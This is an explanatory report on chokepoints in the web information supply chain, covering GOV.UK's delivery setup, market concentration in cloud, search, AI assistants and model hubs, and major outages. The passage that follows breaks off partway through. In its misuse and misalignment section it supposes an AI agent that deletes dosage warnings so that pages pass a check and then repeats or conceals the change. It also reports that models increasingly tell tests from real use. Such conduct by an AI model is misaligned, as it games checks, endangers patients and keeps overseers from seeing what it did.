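# Single points of failure in the information supply chain that advanced AI could exploit

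## What is a single point of failure in the supply of information?

A single point of failure is a part of a system that has no working substitute, so when it fails, everything that depends on it fails too. Engineers look for them in power supplies, bridges and computer networks, but the supply of information has them as well. A statement on a website reaches readers through an information supply chain: a server stores it, a delivery network carries it, search companies index it, archives copy it, AI developers train models on it, and an AI assistant may repeat it in an answer.

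A fairly small number of organisations run these steps for much of the world. If one of them breaks down, readers lose access to the information it carries, and if someone alters that information, readers may keep trusting it. Advanced AI affects both risks because people can use AI systems to attack these organisations, AI systems increasingly do work inside them, and AI assistants have themselves become a step in the chain.

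### The path of one statement

Methotrexate treats some cancers and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis and Crohn's disease. Patients with the autoimmune diseases take it once a week. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, restated that rule in *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020) because some patients were taking it every day by mistake. The regulator knew of 11 UK reports of serious poisoning from accidental daily dosing between January 2006 and July 2020, and some methotrexate overdoses have been fatal. Changing "weekly" to "daily" on that page could therefore kill someone. The change would not look absurd, because some cancer treatments do call for daily methotrexate.

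The MHRA writes the page, and the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, stores it. According to the *Architectural deep-dive of GOV.UK*, when an editor presses "publish", the text enters a database that keeps every edition, then passes to a second that holds only the latest. The site builds the page from the second database. The servers that do this are all in Amazon's data centres in Ireland, according to *Our content delivery network (CDN)*.

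Few readers reach those servers. A reader's browser first looks up the site's numerical address, starting from records that Jisc, a British nonprofit, hosts for the gov.uk domain. The lookup leads to Fastly, an American company that runs a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that keep temporary copies of pages close to readers. Fastly keeps each copy for an hour by default. It answered roughly 93% of requests to GOV.UK from such copies in 2021, according to the site's *Incident report* (2021). Most readers of the methotrexate page therefore see whatever version Fastly sends them.

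Other organisations copy the page for their own purposes. The National Archives preserves government websites using crawlers (programs that visit and save web pages) from MirrorWeb, a company that also hosts the archived data. Common Crawl, a small nonprofit, has built a free archive of more than 9.5 petabytes of web data going back to 2008. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) traces Common Crawl's influence on generative AI and quotes its main crawl engineer as saying that the archive covers only a very small part of the web.

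Outsiders can rarely check whether a model was trained on a particular page, because most developers keep their training data secret. In *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, Majithia and Simperl (2024) instead used "unlearning", a technique for suppressing what a model has learned from chosen material, to test how much language models rely on UK government websites when they answer citizens' questions. They found that the websites were important sources, more so for some subjects than others, but that the government's dataset portal, data.gov.uk, was not.

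The last step is the assistant's answer. An assistant can answer from what it absorbed in training, or it can look up pages when asked, which is known as retrieval. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into search queries when it passes it to outside search providers. OpenAI also runs its own crawler, which a website's delivery network has to let in, so Fastly stands between the methotrexate page and both the assistant and the human reader. Peec AI's *ChatGPT built its own search index* (2026) counts at least eight outside providers besides OpenAI's own index, though this is a vendor's study of a system it can see only from outside. Anthropic's Claude uses Brave Search. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, found Brave on the company's list of suppliers and then got ten citations from Claude that exactly matched Brave's results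 for the same query. Brave was still on the list in June 2026, according to StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors*.

### Single points of failure and chokepoints

Few links on this path are single points of failure in the strict sense. There are several search indexes and other regulators. Swissmedic's *Oral methotrexate and risk of unintentional overdose due to medication errors*, for example, gives the normal dose for arthritis and psoriasis as 10 to 15 mg a week and warns that taking the same amount daily causes severe poisoning. Fastly is better described as a chokepoint, a part through which so much traffic or trust passes that whoever controls it affects most users, even if substitutes exist.

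A substitute may do little to shorten an outage, as GOV.UK's engineers found on 8 June 2021. They had already identified the site's delivery network as "a potential single point of failure" and kept a second one in reserve. When the main network failed that day, taking down GOV.UK and many other websites, they noticed within four minutes. They then waited 15 minutes, as planned, because such faults often clear up quickly and because search and location services worked less well on the reserve network. To switch networks, they had to change the site's address records, and such changes take time to spread across the internet. By the time traffic began to move to the reserve network, the main one was recovering, so they switched back. Visitors had seen error pages for just under an hour.

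The engineers have since worked to shorten the delay. Browsers and other machines were remembering GOV.UK's address for up to an hour, so a switch could take that long to reach everyone. *Give Fastly CNAME records a TTL of 300* (2026) records the decision to cut this to 300 seconds. The reserve network is now Amazon's CloudFront. *Fall back to AWS CloudFront* recommends making the switch by hand, because the engineers had found that their automated tool, which partly depended on Fastly, did not work reliably during a major Fastly incident.

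All of this concerns a failure that everyone could see. A substitute helps only when people know they need it, and a patient who reads the wrong dose on an official page that loads normally has no reason to check a Swiss source.

### Outage and corruption

An outage occurs when a service stops or people cannot reach their data. Corruption occurs when the service keeps running but delivers altered, false or selectively missing content. An outage is easy to notice because every visitor gets an error message and the operator's alarms go off. Corruption produces no error message, so to detect it, someone has to know what the content should have been and compare that with what was delivered.

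Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of its handbook on running large systems, partly disagrees with this division, saying that users typically cannot tell lost data, corrupted data and long unavailability apart. That is fair for the chapter's example of an empty mailbox, because the owner remembers having had mail, but it is less true of a public page that most people are reading for the first time.

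The same chapter contains good evidence that corruption lasts. Of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest involved low-grade corruption or deletion that staff discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went into use. The engineers also show that a system can tolerate much less corruption than downtime. A service that works 99.99% of the time is down for about an hour a year, which most users can tolerate. A two-gigabyte file with 99.99% of its bytes correct may have 200 kilobytes of garbage in it, which usually ruins it, and only a few wrong letters would be enough to ruin the methotrexate page.

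Extra copies are the standard protection against outages, but they can reproduce errors in the original. If Fastly cannot reach GOV.UK's servers in Ireland, it can serve an expired copy up to 24 hours old. If that fails, it turns to three "mirrors", two in Amazon's storage and one in Google's, which hold static copies of all but a few types of page. Software refreshes the mirrors from the live site every night, according to *GOV.UK content mirrors*, so a wrong dose on the live site would end up in them too. Google's engineers warn that automatic replication sends a corrupt record to every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

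Several times a week, GOV.UK's software compares 200 popular pages with their mirrored copies and alerts staff to any differences. This catches a broken mirror. But if someone altered a live page, the two versions would differ only until the next nightly copy, which would put the same error in the mirror.

| Step | Who controls it | When an altered dose would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing database | Government Digital Service, on Amazon's servers | At once |
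| Delivery network | Fastly | Within about an hour |
| Mirrors | Government Digital Service, on Amazon's and Google's storage | After the next nightly copy |
| Government web archive | The National Archives and MirrorWeb | At the next crawl of the site |
| Search indexes | OpenAI, Brave and other search companies | When a crawler next visits |
| Training sets | Common Crawl and AI developers | When a developer next trains on a fresh crawl |

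Copies that are slow to update are more useful here than fast ones. The publishing database keeps old editions and the web archive keeps dated captures, so the correct dose would survive in both, and the staff could restore it once they knew something was wrong. The correction would then follow the same path as the error. It would reach Fastly within the hour and the mirrors by the next day, but it would not reach a model that had already learned the wrong dose.

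The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows how long an error can persist at that end of the chain. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to the scanning of two papers from the 1950s, when software joined words from neighbouring columns. The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through a mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. When the researchers gave models snippets of the original papers, GPT-3 consistently completed them with the phrase, while GPT-2 did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers. The researchers infer that it most likely entered the models through Common Crawl, but they could not inspect the training data. They also point out that filtering out the phrase would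 delete the articles that explain the mistake.

### Accident and attack

An attacker differs from an accident mainly in being able to choose where to strike. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, measured how much that choice matters. They built two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, they placed the links at random, so most nodes had about the same number. They grew the other one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. The chance of linking to node *i* was *k*ᵢ / Σⱼ*k*ⱼ, where *k*ᵢ is the number of links node *i* already has. This kind of growth produces a scale-free network, which has a few heavily connected hubs and many nodes with hardly any links.

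The researchers then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected. They tracked the average length of the shortest path between two nodes and the point at which the network broke into small fragments. They repeated the test on a map of 6,209 of the networks that make up the internet and on a sample of 325,729 web pages.

| Network | Paths after random removal | Paths after removal of the biggest hubs | Share of top nodes removed when it falls apart |
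|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | Lengthen steadily | Much the same as for random removal | 28% |
| Scale-free model | Unchanged at 5% removed | Doubled at 5% removed | 18% |
| Internet map | Unchanged at 2.5% removed | More than tripled at 2.5% removed | About 3% |
| Web sample | Nearly constant | Lengthen | 6.7% |

Most nodes in a scale-free network have few connections, so a random fault nearly always hits one of these, and traffic between the other nodes is barely affected. An attacker can instead target the hubs, which provide the short cuts between other nodes.

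No single hub held either network together, since three per cent of the internet map is still about 190 networks and 6.7% of the web sample is nearly 22,000 pages. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* (2005) raises a deeper objection. A lopsided distribution of links guarantees that some nodes have very many, but not that those nodes sit where the rest of the network depends on them. The only way to find out is to examine the layout of the real network. The maps are also more than a quarter of a century old. Hubs sometimes fail without being attacked, too. GOV.UK attributed its 2021 disruption to a fault at the delivery network.

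A further limit matters more for corruption, because Albert and colleagues studied what happens when a hub disappears. A corrupted hub stays in place, and all its links keep working but carry altered content. Someone who wants to mislead one hub's readers needs only that hub and has every reason to keep it running, whereas cutting readers off may require knocking out a hundred hubs at once.

### Misuse and misalignment

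In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse, in which a person or organisation uses an AI system to do harm, falls under malicious use. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend, is closest to what they call loss of control, which they class as a malfunction. For the information supply chain, it also helps to divide misuse by who commits it, because the defences differ.

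Outsiders have no authority over the link they want to corrupt. They might break into a publisher's account, or they might leave the MHRA's page alone and fill the web with pages that give the wrong dose, hoping that indexes and training sets will pick them up. AI can help with both the intrusion and the writing. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

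Insiders and owners already have the authority to change what people see. A GOV.UK editor has permission to publish, and an engineer at a delivery network may be able to change what it sends. The owner of a search engine can have it rank a page so low that few people see it, and the owner of an AI model can instruct it to answer a question in a certain way. Passwords and login checks do little against such people, and an owner can also dismiss staff who object.

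Misalignment can produce false content without anyone wanting it. Suppose an agency lets an AI agent edit its pages and tells it to clear a backlog of pages that fail an automatic check. The agent might delete the dosage warnings because the pages then pass. This differs from an ordinary mistake, such as misreading "weekly" as "daily", which Bengio and colleagues would count as a problem of reliability. The harm to the patient is the same, but a system that has made a mistake will usually accept a correction, while one that is pursuing the wrong aim may make the change again or conceal it. Testing before release may not reveal which kind of system an agency has, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

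## How concentrated are hosting, cloud, search and AI models?

How far an outage or an altered page spreads depends partly on how many people use the same supplier. Analysts usually measure this by market share, but they count spending for cloud computing, websites for delivery networks, visits for AI assistants and downloads for shared models. These shares are therefore not directly comparable, and some of the figures come from companies with a commercial interest.

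### Cloud computing

Three American companies receive about 61% of business spending on cloud infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of a $168 billion market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). The figures come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm that tracks more than 120 providers. They cover rented computing, platforms for running software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a customer (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Infrastructure Services*).

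Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of firm *i* in per cent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. One firm with 20% adds 400 points, while ten firms with 2% each add 40 in total.

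| Provider | Share, third quarter of 2026 | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2% each | 12 |
| Twelve others | About 1% each | 12 |
| Total | 90% | 1,358 |

The remaining 10% belongs to small providers that together add at most about 10 points, so the index is roughly 1,360. Synergy rounds its shares to whole percentages, which could shift the index by a few dozen points. A market of just over seven equal-sized firms would have the same index (10,000 divided by 1,360). Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so cloud computing counts as only moderately concentrated.

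The cloud market has become slightly less concentrated over the past year. Amazon lost three points of market share and Google gained three, and the big three's combined contribution to the concentration index fell from 1,410 to 1,293. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their combined share at 63% a year earlier, up from 61% in 2023.

Amazon's lead is much bigger when measured by websites instead of money. Webmaster Tips' *Top 25+ Cloud Service Providers by Market Share (2026)* (2026), based on more than four million sites, gives Amazon 46.8%, Google 19.5% and Microsoft 9.5%. These shares cover only the 27.4% of sites where the survey detected a cloud service, and 86.2% of those sites used just one. Some may keep a backup elsewhere that an outside scan would miss, as GOV.UK does with its mirrors, but most small sites probably do not.

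### Delivery networks

Content delivery networks are far more concentrated, at least by number of customers. These networks act as reverse proxies, which are servers that receive requests for a website and answer visitors on its behalf. On 16 July 2026, 23.9% of all websites used Cloudflare, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026). Those sites made up 83.9% of the sites using a reverse proxy that W3Techs recognises.

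On 30 December 2025, Cloudflare had 81.9% of the websites with a known proxy, Amazon's CloudFront 6.3%, Fastly 3.5% and Akamai 3.1% (W3Techs, 2025). These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of almost 6,800, five times the figure for cloud computing. However, 74.5% of all websites used no proxy that W3Techs monitors, so most sites would stay up if Cloudflare failed.

This count gives GOV.UK the same weight as an abandoned hobby blog. Fastly's share looks negligible, although Fastly carries most of the British government's web traffic. Share of page views would be a better guide to how many readers a corrupted network could mislead, and it might well be lower for Cloudflare and higher for Fastly.

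### Web search

In August 2024, a US federal court found that Google had received nearly 90% of American search queries in 2020, and almost 95% of mobile queries. An August 2025 analysis by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, attributed 41.9% of web traffic to Google and 0.19% to ChatGPT, according to PPC Land. These are shares of traffic from all sources rather than of search queries, so they do not contradict the court's findings.

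Cloudflare estimates search shares from the "referer" header, a line the browser sends to a website that identifies the page the visitor came from. This method counts a search only if someone clicks a result. It misses people who read an AI summary at the top of the results page and then leave, even though the search company decided what they read.

Many search sites also have no full web index of their own. DuckDuckGo, for example, takes most of its ordinary links from Microsoft's Bing. In the West, Google, Microsoft, Brave and Mojeek, a small British company, run large general-purpose indexes. OpenAI now does too, if Peec AI's study is right. The count depends on how much of the web an index must cover to qualify, but it is a handful at most.

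This gives the owner of an index a lot of control, as Microsoft showed in 2025. In May it announced that it would close the interface through which outside developers bought Bing search results, and it closed it in August. It pointed customers to a service on its own cloud that feeds search results to AI agents, so developers who wanted a plain list of links had about three months to find another supplier. DuckDuckGo kept its access under a separate agreement with Microsoft.

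### AI assistants and paid access to models

ChatGPT has from 45% to 81% of the market for AI assistants, depending on what the analyst counts. The most detailed figures are Similarweb's estimates of visits to seven assistants' websites, compiled by the marketing agency Momentic in *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). In October 2026, ChatGPT had 56.6% of those visits, down from 73.1% a year earlier. Google's Gemini had 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%, while DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot shared the rest.

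These figures leave out apps, major Chinese services such as Doubao, and assistants built into other products, such as Meta AI. They understate Copilot's share the most, because most people use it inside Windows and Microsoft's other software. They also understate Gemini's share, since many people use it through Android or Google's office software. Fortune (2026) reported data from the analytics company Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of app use on phones fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later.

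ChatGPT's share is much larger when measured by other methods. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that combines website and app sessions.

| What the analyst counted | Date | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|
| App use (Apptopia) | Early 2026 | 45.3% |
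| Visits to seven assistants' websites (Similarweb) | October 2026 | 56.6% |
| Visits sent to other websites (Statcounter) | April 2026 | 76.85% |
| Website and app sessions at six assistants (Graphite) | September 2026 | Over 81% |

The sources disagree on whether ChatGPT's market share has fallen below 50%. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported such a fall in June, but Similarweb's monthly figure for ChatGPT was lowest in May, at 53.7%, and has risen since. The sources agree that ChatGPT leads and that it lost ground between early 2025 and spring 2026.

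Similarweb's October shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,970, down from about 5,580 a year earlier. The October index is equivalent to a market of about two and a half equal-sized assistants, though including the missing services would lower the index. The leader varies by country. In September 2026, Gemini was narrowly ahead in Italy, while DeepSeek had 73.2% of visits to these seven assistants in China and ChatGPT had 68.2% in the UK.

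Counts of chatbot visits leave out paid access, in which a company's software sends questions directly to a developer's model and puts the answers into its own product. Readers may not know which model wrote those answers. Such access brings in about 45% of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). Claude's 11.7% share of visits therefore misses a large part of its reach, although the revenue figure gives little indication of the size of its rivals.

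### Model hubs

Developers who run a model on their own machines usually download it from Hugging Face. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Hugging Face, report in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that it has been the main global site for sharing open-weight models since 2019. They studied 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025.

Downloads on Hugging Face are extremely uneven. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most popular models, 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each. The company's mid-year analysis, as summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), found that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a figure of 80%, but it credits this to *Model statistics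 of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), a community post on Hugging Face's site, so the figure is not an independent check on the company's.

The concentration of downloads on popular files is separate from dependence on the company that hosts them. Someone who could alter files on the site might reach users of every model. Taking over one publisher's account would reach only that publisher's users, though there can still be a very large number of them. *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman, 2026) reports that one small model had 255.4 million downloads, 9.1% of the total for the 3,000 most downloaded models in a snapshot from 9 July 2026. The model converts sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings, and developers use models of this kind to find passages relevant to a question.

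Friedman warns that downloads measure how often machines fetch files. A program that fetches a model every time it starts is counted each time, but a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of people from it is counted once. The figures show which files many systems would fetch again after someone altered them, but are a poor guide to how many people read the models' output.

### When rivals share a supplier

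All these market shares are calculated as if competitors were independent. Suppose five assistants each have 20% of the market, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 5 × 20² = 2,000. If three of them use one company's web index and two use another's, the web indexes have 60% and 40% of the market, and their HHI is 60² + 40² = 5,200. If all five use the same web index, the HHI is 10,000. Readers could change assistants several times and still get answers drawn from the same altered pages.

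The concentration of search indexes behind AI assistants is hard to measure because developers disclose so little about which ones their assistants use. As far as outsiders can tell, Claude relies on Brave's index and ChatGPT on several. Using several indexes may dilute a false result, but it also gives an attacker more places to plant one.

Cloud companies form a similar shared layer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records that Google signed a $10 billion cloud contract with Meta and that OpenAI serves its models through Google Cloud, although both companies compete with Google's Gemini. OpenAI has also committed to buying another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud. Yet Synergy's figures count OpenAI and Anthropic as separate cloud providers, OpenAI with about 1% of the market and Anthropic with 2%. This lowers the concentration index, even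 though both rent much of their computing from the largest providers. If all of Anthropic's 2% ran on Amazon's machines, counting it under Amazon would raise the index by 104.

Competing AI developers can also share a supplier of training data. Cen and colleagues found reports that Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels data, had worked for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. A mistake or a deliberate change at Scale AI could have reached the models of all four. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025.

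### A map of who supplies whom

Cen and colleagues have made the most ambitious attempt to trace such ties. They started with 36 companies and research groups that provide large AI models. For every month from November 2022 to October 2026, their software searched Google for news of partnerships, deals and investments involving each one. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded, owned or worked with whom from the more than 13,000 documents found. This yielded about 9,700 organisations. The researchers removed organisations that appeared fewer than three times and ties that were unclear, ended or irrelevant, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties.

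The simplest measure of an organisation's importance in such a network is its degree, the number of ties it has. Betweenness measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest route between two others. For an organisation *v*, it is the average, over all pairs of other organisations *s* and *t*, of σₛₜ(*v*) / σₛₜ, where σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes from *s* to *t* and σₛₜ(*v*) is the number of those passing through *v*. Google's score of 0.163, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, means it lies on roughly one in six of these routes.

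| Organisation | Degree, main types of tie | Betweenness, main types of tie | Degree, supply ties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 | 426 |
| NVIDIA | 1,163 | 0.120 | 275 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 | 331 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 | 311 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.071 | 236 |
| Amazon | 522 | 0.040 | 198 |
| Meta | 488 | 0.029 | 146 |
| Snowflake | 481 | 0.050 | 163 |
| Hugging Face | 254 | 0.015 | 140 |

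Snowflake, a data-storage company, has fewer ties than Amazon but a higher betweenness, a difference that counting ties alone would miss. The map includes only publicly reported relationships, and start-ups rarely announce that they rent Amazon's servers, so it is not good evidence that the AI industry could do without Amazon more easily than Snowflake.

The starting list has an even stronger effect. All 15 organisations in the full ranking were on it, or own a division that was. The researchers say their coverage is densest around large model providers, so the ranking is good evidence of how those firms compare with each other, but weak evidence that no other organisation matters as much. Cloudflare, for example, was not a starting point. The search was also in English, ran from San Francisco and missed paywalled pages and private contracts. About 80% of the relationships appeared in only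 one document in a given month. The extraction itself seems sound. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every detail, one had the wrong status and four no longer had a source to check.

To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues gave each company a "share" equal to its portion of the reported relationships between companies. They expressed shares as fractions, so a monopoly scores 1 on the index.

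| Part of the network | Companies | Held by the top 10% | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |

The scores can't be compared with the much higher 0.136 that the cloud market would get on this scale, because they weight every relationship equally, whether it is a multibillion-dollar supply contract or a small pilot project. The researchers expect that shares based on revenue would show more concentration.

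They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The share held by the top 10% has grown since late 2023, as has the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. But the equivalent number of equal firms has also risen, which indicates less concentration. This is probably because many small companies have joined the network, making the companies more unequal as a group even while the largest ones lose some of their share of the total.

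To find chokepoints, the researchers sorted the network into clusters of organisations with many ties to one another, then counted each organisation's neighbours in other clusters. Google had 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and NVIDIA 443. In computing and hardware, NVIDIA had 165 and the next company, AMD, had only 48. For models, the leading counts were closer together, with OpenAI at 213, Google at 177 and Anthropic at 168.

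Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing companies and measuring the effect, as Albert and colleagues did with their networks. The map also doesn't record whether a customer with two suppliers could manage with one. It counts investments as ties, although a company can keep its service running for years after an investor fails. Counting ties can also miss dependence further up the supply chain. TSMC, which manufactures chips, is the most "upstream" company in the supply network, meaning that it tends to supply others more than they supply it, yet it is not among the 15 companies with the most ties.

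### How long it takes to switch

A provider's high market share is less dangerous if its customers can switch quickly. GOV.UK can change content delivery networks in minutes, but only because its engineers keep a second one in reserve. The other switching times here are rough estimates based on the work involved.

| Link | Ready substitute? | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, for a reader | Yes | A minute or so |
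| Delivery network | Yes, for a site with a reserve | Minutes; days or more without one |
| Paid model access | Usually | Hours to change the connection, weeks to test the answers |
| Model hub | Yes, for anyone who kept a copy | Minutes with a copy; uncertain without |
| Web index | A few, for those who can license one | Days to months |
| Cloud provider | Several, but rarely ready to take over | Weeks for a simple site, months or more for a large system |
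| Advanced AI chips | Few at NVIDIA's scale | Months to years |

The cloud computing market looks the most competitive of those measured here, but leaving a provider means copying the data and often rewriting software that relies on that provider's own databases and login systems. If Amazon's Irish servers failed, GOV.UK's mirrors would keep the methotrexate advice readable, but editors could not use the mirrors to correct it.

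Chips are even harder to replace, though a supply failure would take longer to affect readers. If NVIDIA stopped shipping chips, those already in data centres would keep running and AI assistants would keep answering. By contrast, a search company that relies on an outside index would have no new results to show once its licence ended. It could license another index within days if a provider agreed, but to build its own, it would have to crawl and rank billions of pages before it could answer ordinary queries well.

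## What happens when a host, a cloud or an archive fails?

A ready substitute helps only if it can take the extra load. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's software moved traffic from failing email servers to healthy ones, and the healthy ones then failed too. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the outage cut off 450 million users from their inboxes for nearly a day.

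### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, sits behind gateway servers that receive each connection and pass it on. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a Windows fix made for these servers, but it had a defect that caused "lock contention". A lock lets only one software task at a time use a shared piece of data. Under heavy load, so many tasks queued for the same lock that a server ran out of processing power and memory.

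The problem was worse on newer machines, which have more processor cores and so run more tasks at once. Microsoft had tested the fix mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July update defect* (2026). The fix passed those tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

In its final incident report, Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had shifted onto the Exchange gateways, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. The company says servers without the defect would have handled all three at once. In its preliminary report five days earlier, it had blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated fault.

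A simplified example with invented numbers shows how harmless conditions can add up. Suppose there are 100 servers and the defect makes any server seize up when its load exceeds 1 unit. If *n* working servers share a total load *L*, each carries *L* / *n*. Ordinary traffic is 70 units, Teams adds 10 and the daily peak adds another 10. Maintenance removes 14 servers, close to the real figure of nearly 14%.

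| Conditions | Total load | Working servers | Load on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 70 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Teams and the daily peak | 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Maintenance and either Teams or the peak | 80 | 86 | 0.93 |
| All three | 90 | 86 | 1.05 |

Any two of the conditions leave the servers below the limit, but all three together push them over it. When the first server fails, the other 85 carry 1.06 units each, so another fails and the load on the rest rises again. Once half have failed, each remaining server carries more than 2 units. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and automatically moving traffic to healthy servers speeds it up.

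The cascade in Microsoft's Exchange outage disabled more than 80% of the gateway servers in less than two hours. According to measurements by the network-monitoring company Kentik, reported in CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*, traffic first fell sharply in Santiago and Chicago. Within 14 minutes, half of the 32 worst-affected locations were handling less than half their normal traffic. Within an hour, total Exchange traffic was down 84%.

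Microsoft had barriers to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others, but they did not work. It also could not move Exchange to a different gateway "for scale reasons", according to the preliminary report reprinted in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The gateway was therefore a single point of failure in the strict sense, even though it consisted of many servers in dozens of places.

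Restarting the servers did not solve the problem, because people's phones and computers kept trying to connect. Connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above the expected level, while connections that carried a reply fell to about 27% of that level. If each retry took as much work as a normal connection, 68% more load in the example above would mean about 151 units, more than all 100 servers could handle. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the effects of a fault keep an outage going after the original trigger has gone.

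Engineers normally undo a faulty update by restoring the previous version, but their tools for this work best on recent changes, and this update was months old. So they wrote a new update that restored the old Windows code and began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November. They then brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia-Pacific and Europe. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft did not declare it over until the following morning.

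Hospitals, police departments and schools had to work around the outage. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) includes a report that some doctors could not send patients important updates about medication changes. A patient whose methotrexate dose had just changed might have kept taking the old one. The outage also knocked out Defender, Microsoft's security software, so some customers lost part of their protection against attack along with their email.

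However, Microsoft lost no email. It gave incoming messages extra time to arrive, and desktop versions of Outlook should have kept unsent messages until the program reconnected. There is also no sign that anyone received an altered message. Once service returned, people could rely on their email as much as before.

### Did AI play a part?

Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". US officials also ruled out cyberattacks in this and several other outages that month, including one at the Federal Aviation Administration that led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, instead pointed to companies patching vulnerabilities on a "much larger scale" than before.

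AI could be one reason for that, since AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in recent months. Deutscher reports that administrators now have to install fixes more often and have less time to prepare each one, which increases the risk of human error. The Microsoft outage partly fits this explanation, because the defect arrived in a fix. But the fix ran for months before it failed, and nothing published so far indicates that AI found the problem the fix addressed.

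People also dispute whether changes made with AI tools caused the failures at Amazon's online store in March 2026. If they did, the failures would be examples of error rather than misuse or misalignment.

### Backups that share a weakness

The Microsoft outage was a common-cause failure, in which one event makes several supposedly separate parts fail together. The spare gateway servers had the same defect as the ones they replaced. Other large outages had a similar weakness, though the shared part was different each time.

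Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in software that was itself redundant. Programs reach DynamoDB, an Amazon database service on which many other services depend, by looking up its numerical addresses. One Amazon system regularly draws up a new plan of these addresses. Three copies of another system, called enactors, put the plans into effect, and each runs in a separate group of data centres so that the loss of one group does not stop the updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* explains how two of the enactors got in each other's way:

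1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second enactor put a much newer plan into effect.
3. The delayed enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second enactor cleaned up old plans, including the one now in use. This removed every address for the database in northern Virginia.

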